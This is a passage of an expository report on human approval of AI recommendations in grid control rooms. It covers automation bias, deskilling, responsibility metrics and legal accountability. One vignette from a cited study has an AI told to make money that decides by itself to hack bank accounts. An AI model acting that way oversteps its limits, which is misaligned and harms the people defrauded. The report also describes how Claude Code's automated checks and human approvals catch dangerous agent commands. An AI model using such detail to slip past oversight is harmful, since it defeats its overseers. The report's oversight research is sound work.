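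An operator who can only accept or reject a tool's recommendation to open line B is doing trivial monitoring. Choosing from the 20 to 30 plans that GridOptions offers is closer to an endpoint action. It would be involved interaction if operators could rule out a substation, look at the new plans, adjust a limit and ask again.

"Trivial" is a harsh word for the power to stop a machine, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that this power can be crucial for safety. The theory also suits a power grid less well than a calculation, because a stopped program produces nothing, while electricity keeps flowing after an operator rejects a recommendation. The operator's answer therefore matters a great deal, even though it can't improve the recommendation. For example, if line A is about to overload and the operator rejects a plan to open line B, a relay will disconnect line A unless the operator finds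 another remedy in time.

### Whether responsibility trades off against explanation

Chiodo and colleagues claim that an arrangement that makes a decision easier to explain unavoidably makes legal responsibility for it harder to assign. Each real question gives the person a glimpse of what the software is doing, so many exchanges break one large black box into several smaller ones. They also mix the person's contribution with the software's, and if something fails, nobody may be able to tell which answer led to it. With a single approval at the end, the person's part is easy to identify, but everything before it stays hidden.

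The paper argues for the trade-off but does not prove it, because its mathematics defines the three arrangements but does not cover responsibility. The claim also holds better for accountability than for causal responsibility. A single click shows who approved the opening of line B, but not how much difference the approval made.

A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little it can explain to know whether a human or a machine made a decision. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit a pedestrian crossing the road. The Uber employee at the wheel could brake or take over but could not otherwise influence the software, and had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

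The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and it was easy to name the person responsible. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver alone, even though the software had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and the company had a poor safety culture.

Longer exchanges can be easier to untangle than the researchers suggest. For example, a tool might always ask the operator the same three questions before it makes a plan: whether it may use a certain substation, how many switching actions are acceptable, and whether to favour low line loading or simplicity. The questions help explain the plan, and an investigator who has the original data and software can test how much each answer mattered by changing it, rerunning the tool and checking whether it still recommends opening line B.

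This method fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. Changing the first answer may then lead to a question the operator never saw, and nobody knows how the operator would have answered it. The trade-off therefore remains for open-ended exchanges, but designers can avoid much of it by asking fixed questions. Chiodo and colleagues themselves note that a fixed series of questions is equivalent to one choice from a long list. Twenty yes-or-no questions would replace a list of more than a million options, which no operator could read.

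### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Approval adds little if people accept whatever the machine proposes. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

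Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

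Experience helped but did not come close to solving the problem. The size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary screening, because real systems make far fewer errors and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

An AI tool can do similar damage by failing to give a warning. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect holds in control rooms, an operator may be less likely to spot an overload on line C when the tool has flagged only line A.

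There is little evidence that training protects people from bad AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Doctors whose AI advice contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

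In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI system or from a human expert. This suggests that the weakness is not specific to advice from machines. Requiring a second person's approval may therefore help less than it seems to if that person sees the first person's conclusion before forming a view.

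Programmers who work with AI agents get many more approval requests than doctors do. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because users would also approve 97 per cent if three requests in every hundred were harmful and they caught all of them.

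A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

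Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six commands that the check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point to the share blocked by the check alone.

This is the most direct estimate here of what an approver contributes, and it is discouraging. But it comes from a company that was arguing for the automated check as its new default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, so engineers guarding their own systems might well do better.

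A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users grant it more freedom as they gain experience. Some of this may reflect justified trust.

When the automated check is on, a second program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the program blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the person starts receiving approval requests again. This probably makes the agent safer, but it also makes machine decisions harder to tell from human ones. An action can pass review without a person seeing it, so a record of approvals would have to show who or what gave each one.

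### What happens to skill

An approver who can't do the task unaided has little basis for rejecting a machine's answer. The best-known evidence on loss of skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then performed some procedures with it and some without.

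The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

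The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The later group of patients included more men, but men have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences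 between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, since some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few procedures in the last phase.

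The Polish result is the more worrying one for a control room, because if a tool fails on a busy afternoon, the operators will have been using it that morning and won't have months to readjust. But AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

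### How far this carries over to infrastructure

The figures from medicine and software don't transfer directly to a power grid, but part of the explanation probably does. People check less when advice is usually right, and less still after many similar requests. Both conditions apply to grid operators, who receive usually correct advice and a great many alarms. Handling those alarms is more like approving an agent's commands than reading a mammogram.

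Expertise and real consequences appear to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence, and they include all four that found none. Operators are experts doing their own work, so results from paid online workers probably overstate how often operators would miss a bad command.

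Operators can also test a recommendation in a simulator before acting on it, a substantial advantage over radiologists, who have no equivalent. But if the simulation starts from the same wrong forecast as the recommendation, the wrong plan will still pass the test. Operators may also have only minutes before the remedy is no longer available, while a radiologist can usually look again.

Loss of skill could be worse on a grid than in a hospital. The Polish doctors still guided the instrument and looked at the screen in every procedure, but a grid operator with a good planning tool might go months without searching for a remedy by hand.

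Control-room experiments also have limits. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which 92 participants, in four equal groups, handled alarms with different levels of support. One group had an AI decision-support system. Most participants were engineering students and their mean age was 25, so they knew the chemistry but had not spent years on shift. The study compared how well each kind of support works, not how often operators accept bad advice.

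Air traffic control is an example of where a human approver might contribute the most. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) considers systems that predict aircraft trajectories and recommend ways to avoid collisions. Such a system can resolve one conflict and create another, or lack information that the controller has. A controller with that information can correct the system in ways that checking its calculations could not. Mussi and colleagues still consider it an open question how far human oversight is feasible in such settings.

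*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. They said the volatile power system demands more active balancing and saw automation as essential, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant about new ones. The sample is too small to represent the profession, and the questionnaire recorded attitudes rather than what operators do during an alarm. Still, their doubts concern tools they have worked with, and a company introducing AI would benefit from asking about them.

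The lead author's thesis, *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), describes the same tension in more detail. Svensson found through interviews and questionnaires that volatile supply has shifted operators from monitoring towards action, while experts expect automation to make the work more passive again. For example, staff had mainly used the telephone to activate reserves in a market that helps balance the Nordic grid, but the grid companies were automating this. An operator who no longer makes the calls loses a regular source of practice and information, and may need both when the automation fails.

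### Making approval count

Human review works well in some settings. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

A smaller trial with 50 doctors had a different result. On complex written cases, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so in this case adding a doctor made the result worse.

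Sánchez offers a plausible explanation, which neither trial tested. In breast screening, the AI marks a place on an image, and the radiologist can quickly look at it. Checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. A grid tool that shows which line will overload, when, and on what forecast would give the operator something specific to check, unlike a tool that presents only a finished switching plan.

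Explanations alone are not enough. Many are approximations that a separate method produces afterwards, and they can increase trust without helping operators tell good advice from bad. Mussi and colleagues prefer to let operators change an assumption, see how that affects the recommendation and learn where the tool is weak.

The kind of decision a person is asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Some of these rejections will be changes of mind rather than corrections of errors, but people still seem to engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with many small ones. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally, which is sensible only if they haven't already reviewed dozens of other requests that day.

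Another option is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. This is one form of cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that makes people think before they accept advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites experiments with such designs, which are meant to reduce overreliance. Sánchez's review also includes forming a view first, as a proposal that still needs testing. On a grid, the operator would enter a plan before seeing the tool's, as the designers of GridOptions hope to allow.

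Making an independent plan takes time, which operators may not have. An operator who must choose a remedy by 14:50 can easily spend five minutes on a plan at 14:00, but doing so at 14:44 would be reckless. A company could require independent plans for problems that the tool forecasts hours ahead and drop the requirement in emergencies. Operators would then keep some practice in finding remedies, and the company would learn how often they disagree with the tool.

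Practising manual operation serves the same purpose more directly. Svensson concludes that operators need recurrent training to handle system failures and to remain able to run the grid by hand. The colonoscopy studies strengthen the case for this training but do not show how much practice is enough. A company could find out by measuring its operators' unaided performance in a simulator. It could also insert a known bad recommendation into an exercise and count how many operators reject it, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

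People cannot approve every decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure and matches them to the stakes of the decision and the time available.

| Mode | Person's role | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Actions too fast for people, such as balancing load within milliseconds, inside preset safety limits |
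| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can override or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network and other high-consequence actions |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery and unexpected events |

Sharma and Pursiainen expect companies to combine these modes or switch between them. Google's cooling system already does this, since its operators set the limits in advance and can take over at any moment. Sharma and Pursiainen based the scheme on existing research and standards and have not tested whether it reduces failures. Its main strength is that it reserves human attention for decisions that a person has time to consider.

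The scheme reserves mandatory approval for actions with severe consequences, but it is less clear about what an approver must be able to do. An approver who can only accept or reject is doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. Suppose a town has lost power and an AI tool proposes an order for reconnecting its districts. An operator who knows that the hospital's backup generator is failing needs to be able to move the hospital to the top of the list. An operator who can only accept or reject must either approve a plan that leaves the hospital waiting or leave the whole town without power.

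## Measuring the human share of a decision

An operator who can rearrange a plan contributes more to a decision than one who can only accept or reject it. Several groups of researchers have tried to quantify this difference in causal responsibility. Some look for patterns across many decisions, while others take a single decision and work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

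### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share with entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess it, and a certain event has none.

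The model splits a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A human and a machine can both contribute at each stage. Let Z be the action finally carried out, and let A be everything the machine contributed (Douer and Meyer write Y for this). H(Z|A) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for an observer who knows A. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

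human share = H(Z|A) / H(Z)

The human share is 0 when the machine's output completely determines the action, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 when the output gives no information about the action. The model is built on the assumption that anything the machine's output doesn't explain comes from the human.

When a tool only gives advice, A is its recommendation and Z is what the operator did. A company can calculate the numerator of the fraction from its records as H(A,Z) − H(A), where H(A,Z) is the entropy of the pairs of recommendation and action. Two later papers on the model print H(Z) instead of H(A) as the subtracted term, which generally gives a wrong result.

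Suppose a tool recommends opening line B in half of all situations and leaving it closed in the other half. The operator departs from either recommendation 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the operator follows 475 recommendations to open the line and 475 to leave it closed, and departs from 25 of each. The line therefore opens in 500 cases out of 1,000, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For an observer who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

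H(Z|A) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

and the human share is about 0.29. If the operator departs from only 1 per cent of recommendations, the share is about 0.08.

The share is well above the rate of disagreement because even rare departures add a lot of uncertainty. It also depends on how often the tool recommends each action. If the tool recommends opening the line in only 10 per cent of situations and the operator still departs from 5 per cent of recommendations of each kind, the share rises to 0.49. Two control rooms with equally independent operators can therefore have very different shares.

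The other 0.71 in the first example is an overlap between recommendation and action that the statistics can't assign to either party. The same formula applied to the machine would give a share of zero, not 0.71, because the operator takes every final action, so an observer who knows the operator's choices has no uncertainty left about Z.

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with an operator who decides whether to engage. They described the machine and the operator by their sensitivity, meaning how well each tells targets from harmless objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the human share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both perform poorly.

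These figures assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities. If the operator and the designers weigh false alarms and missed targets very differently, the operator has reason to discount even an excellent machine's advice, and the human share of the decision rises.

The model gives the same score whether the operator must approve an action or can only veto it, as long as the information is the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these arrangements is sometimes smaller than people think. But the model leaves out time, so the score doesn't change if the operator has only seconds to object.

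### Where the score misleads

A high score is not evidence of good judgement. An operator who ignores the tool and flips a coin scores 1, because knowing the recommendation does not help predict how the coin will land.

A low score can also hide a real contribution. Suppose an expert works out every switching decision before looking at the screen, and the tool independently reaches the same answer 99 times in 100. The expert scores about 0.08, the same as a colleague who approves every recommendation except for one slip in every hundred. If the company switched the tool off, the expert would make the same decisions, but the colleague might have no plan. The formula doesn't account for what either of them intended before seeing the recommendation.

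The score can even miss an influence that is plain from the figures. The earlier tool that recommended line B in every overload raised how often operators opened it from 60 to 80 times in 100, yet the human share under ResQu is still 1, because a recommendation that never varies can't help an observer predict which 20 cases will turn out differently.

In all these cases, the formula correctly measures how well the machine's output predicts the action. But this is a poor measure of whether the output caused the action when the human and the machine work from the same facts, as they normally do in a control room.

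### Tests in a laboratory and a dairy

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. An automatic classifier showed its own judgment with a red or green light. The researchers controlled how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the classifier was. Each student judged 100 items with each of two classifiers, the first 50 mainly for practice.

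| Student's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with low accuracy used two highly accurate classifiers. One weighed errors as the students did, and the measured human share was 43 per cent, compared with a predicted 12 per cent. The other missed almost no defects but raised many more false alarms. The students relied on it much less, and the measured human share was 85 per cent, compared with a predicted 73 per cent.

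Across the six conditions, predicted and measured human shares correlated at 0.98. The model therefore ranks situations well, but the shares it predicts can be far off. The largest errors came when a weak human worked with a strong machine, the situation many fields are moving toward as they adopt AI. In that case, the measured share was more than three times the predicted one.

The extra human involvement did harm in that case. The students with low accuracy overrated their ability and would have made better decisions by always following the accurate classifier. Their error was the opposite of automation bias. A company that set a minimum human share as a target might therefore encourage its operators to overrule good advice.

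The students judged their own contribution quite accurately, although they seem to have based their judgments more on how good the classifier looked than on how much they had used it.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk containers alert the operator when a container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and if the operator trusts the alert, the detergent ruins the milk.

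The alerts are right 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the alert has a 99.8 per cent chance of being right. Climbing up to inspect a container that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing one that still holds milk costs 5,040. For an operator who doubts the alert, inspecting therefore costs about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, and if operators do so, the alert predicts the action perfectly and the human share is zero.

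Douer and colleagues described to five employees an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the accident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the other three gave similar answers. The researchers see this as a sign that people tend to hold others more responsible than themselves, whereas the students in the laboratory had rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The researchers call the five answers anecdotal, and they are too few to settle the matter.

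In the story, the supervisor rightly points out that the operator could have called the shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The model allowed only two actions, flushing the container or climbing up to look inside. A call would have taken far less time than the 15-minute inspection. An analyst who leaves out a realistic option can make it look as if the human made no decision.

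### Judging a single past decision

An investigator can't calculate entropy for a single accident, because one event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer's *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) keeps the original formula for repeated past decisions and adds two measures for a single decision.

One of them covers the information behind the decision. In their worked example, problems are present in 20 per cent of cases. A warning system reports a problem, but the operator's own reading strongly suggests that all is well. With the warning alone, the probability of a problem would be 72 per cent. With the operator's reading alone, it would be 1 per cent. A rational person who combined both would arrive at 8 per cent. The measure compares the combined estimate with each of the others, using a standard distance between probability distributions called the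 Jensen–Shannon distance:

human share = distance from the machine's estimate / (distance from the machine's estimate + distance from the human's estimate)

The combined estimate is far from the machine's and close to the human's, so the human share is 79 per cent.

The other measure scores how reasonable the action was. Douer and Meyer assign a value to every possible result and calculate the expected value of each action. The best action scores 1, and a worse one scores e^(−*d*), where *d* is the gap between its expected value and that of the best action. In the example, the operator ignores the warning and the problem turns out to be real. The decision still scores 1, because the probability of a real problem was 8 per cent, which made ignoring the warning clearly the better choice.

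Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful because people who know that a town lost power easily conclude that somebody decided badly. But the score depends on the unit of value. An action that was 1,000 euros worse than the best one scores almost 0 if the company counts in euros, and 0.999 if it counts in millions. The 79 per cent also describes how a rational operator would have weighed the evidence, while the actual operator may never have looked at the reading.

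Douer and Meyer suggest applying these measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after it failed to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends on how many false warnings the systems produced, but Douer and Meyer do not carry out the calculation.

### Counting what would have had to change

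Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from counterfactuals and need no statistics. They define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, and each supporter's degree is 1/6. A party that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

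Suppose an AI agent issues a command that would cut off a town. An automated check and a human reviewer can each block the command on their own.

| What happens | Automated check | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both examine the command and reject it, so the town keeps its power | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The check rejects it first, and the reviewer, who would also have rejected it, never sees it | 1/2 | 0 |
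| Both let it through, and the town loses power | 1 | 1 |

When both reject the command, neither rejection was necessary, and one fact would have to change before either made a difference. When both let it through, either could have saved the town by rejecting it, so each has the full degree of responsibility. The degrees in the last row add up to 2 because they are not shares of a whole. This avoids the common mistake, after an accident, of assuming that one party is less responsible because another also failed.

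The method requires complete knowledge of how the parts fit together and what each would have done. In the second row, the check's degree is 1/2 only because the reviewer would also have rejected the command. If the reviewer would have approved it, the check's degree is 1. In Anthropic's test with hired programmers, most approved a dangerous command, so an investigator shouldn't assume that an idle reviewer would have caught the error.

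The count also leaves out how many ways a party could have made a difference. Suppose that stopping a plan takes an objection from the shift supervisor and from either of two operators, and nobody objects. All three have a degree of 1/2, although only the supervisor was irreplaceable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes the Shapley value instead, a method from game theory that averages a party's contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. It would give the supervisor 2/3 and each operator 1/6.

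Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, through a degree of blame, which is a party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has live bullets. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An operator who approves a switching plan knowing that one such plan in 100 causes an outage would have a degree of blame of 0.01. If the operator should have read a maintenance notice that put the risk at one in four, an investigator could reasonably use 0.25, because Chockler and Halpern allow for what a person ought to have known.

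Chockler reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern reviews a refinement in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that takes account of what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. Douer and Meyer object that the method deals with one known set of actions and so can't help a designer predict the operator's average contribution. The objection is fair for an engineer planning a control room, but much less so for someone investigating an accident.

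### Comparing the system with people working alone

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each part of a system depends on the others and on chance. An analyst can change one equation and calculate what would have happened.

In the arrangement they study, an AI decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the rest to a person. The blameworthiness of this arrangement is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision compared with people deciding every case. It is zero if there is no increase, and a discount applies if the AI saves money or time. For a single error, the analyst asks whether a person deciding alone would have made it too:

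- If the person would have got it right, the error was avoidable. Responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the rule for passing cases on.
- If the person would also have got it wrong and the AI did pass the case on, responsibility falls on the person who decided it.
- If the person would also have got it wrong but the AI kept the case, responsibility falls on the AI and the designer of the rule.

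The last rule applies even though passing the case on would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify it by what each party could be expected to know. When the AI decided, it had no reason to assume that a person would fail, so a responsible system should have asked for help.

A test of the framework used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and another 85 that the stand-in would also have made. The AI had referred only two of those 85 cases to the stand-in, so under the framework's rules the human is responsible for two of the 158 errors. Most of the errors occurred because the AI was overconfident and decided cases itself instead of referring them.

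This result is useful for infrastructure because it draws attention to the rule that determines when a person sees a case. However, the researchers used a neural network in place of a doctor and could run it on every image. A grid company can't rerun its operators that way, especially once the tool has shaped their habits. The framework also doesn't yet cover sequences of decisions, such as an agent taking 29 actions before a person steps in.

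### The data each method needs

| Method | What the infrastructure company must supply |
|---|---|
| ResQu, average share | Recommendations matched with actions over many similar decisions, from a period in which neither the tool nor the operators' habits changed |
| ResQu, prediction for a planned system | The accuracy of the tool and of operators working alone, how often real problems occur, and the cost of each kind of error |
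| Measures for a single decision | What the tool displayed, what the operator knew independently, the tool's rates of false alarms and misses, and the cost of each result |
| Degree of responsibility | A full map of the people and safeguards that could have changed the outcome, and what each did or would have done |
| Structural causal model | The rule for passing cases to people, the results of past decisions, and a credible estimate of what people would have decided alone |

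Estimating the average share takes more data than a company might expect. If an operator departs from five recommendations in 100, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 per cent. In the balanced example, this puts the human share between 0.12 and 0.51, too wide a range to be of much use. With 50 departures in 1,000 decisions, the range narrows to between 0.23 and 0.35. A tool that gives advice every five minutes will produce 1,000 cases in days, but 1,000 cases of congestion serious enough to require switching may take years to accumulate, and the supplier will probably have updated the model by then.

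The degree of responsibility is the most practical method for a rare accident because an investigator can apply it to a single event, but it also relies most on judgement about what people would have done. Simulator exercises that include a known bad recommendation could replace some of that judgement with evidence.

### How people assign responsibility without a formula

Managers, judges and the public will usually rely on their own sense of who caused an accident. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on such judgments with British and American volunteers. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, volunteers rated the AI's causal contribution at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2.

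The ratings reversed when the user also told the AI to hack the accounts, with 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the AI instead gave a person that same explicit order, the person who carried it out scored 84. People apparently see an AI that follows orders as less free to refuse than a human who does.

The ratings also depended on how the researchers described the system. When they added a developer who had skipped safety tests, the user's rating fell but the AI's hardly changed. When they presented the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. An accident report that describes the software as several components could therefore make the operator look less responsible than one that describes it as a single system.

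Grid accidents are seldom so clear, and people seem to judge unclear cases differently. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people about two-member bank teams that had made a harmful error in processing loans, without indicating which member was at fault. In four studies, people assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a human teamed with an AI than to one teamed with another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human in the team.

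Both groups of researchers point to perceived autonomy to explain their results, which look contradictory. People hold an AI responsible when they know it chose the harmful act, but assume the human had more freedom to decide when they don't know who chose. If that carries over to control rooms, an operator has more to lose from a poor record of who decided than the tool's supplier. However, these are reactions to short written stories, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their studies in advance.

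Operators' sense of responsibility depends on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and an AI blocked up to five of them as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt less that they had caused it, than those with two or more. They did not hold the developer more responsible in turn.

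Two options were enough to restore the feeling, and adding more made no clear difference. Accuracy improved only when the AI left a single action, which was also when people felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the feeling by offering a pseudo-choice. A grid tool that showed its preferred plan beside an obviously bad one might make operators feel responsible for a decision the software had already made.

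## Who answers when something goes wrong

An operator can feel responsible for an outage without being morally or legally responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be blamed when software that learns from data contributes to an accident. By December 2026, European and American lawmakers had nonetheless imposed duties on the companies that build and use such software, though some of the most relevant rules did not apply yet.

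### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm caused by computer systems. A system has so many builders and operators that nobody's part in a failure looks decisive. Engineers regard bugs as inevitable, which makes any particular bug look like bad luck. People blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

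The standard example of "many hands" is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how the machine massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a weak response to earlier accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, that she missed the one that mattered. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

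Nissenbaum's barriers make responsible people hard to find. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) makes the more radical claim that there can be none. Most philosophers accept that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, could have known what might happen, and were free to act otherwise. Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine people's control and knowledge. The less people can direct or correct a machine's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

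In the example of line B, the supplier's engineers chose the data and the training method, but they neither chose the recommendation nor could have predicted it. The operator saw the recommendation but not how the tool had arrived at it. If neither the engineers nor the operator had enough control and knowledge, the town has lost power and nobody can fairly be blamed, which is called a responsibility gap.

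Matthias's argument is much stronger for models that keep learning in use, because they can come to behave in ways their developers never tested. The engineers who wrote GridOptions' objectives can explain and foresee far more of what it does.

### The moral crumple zone

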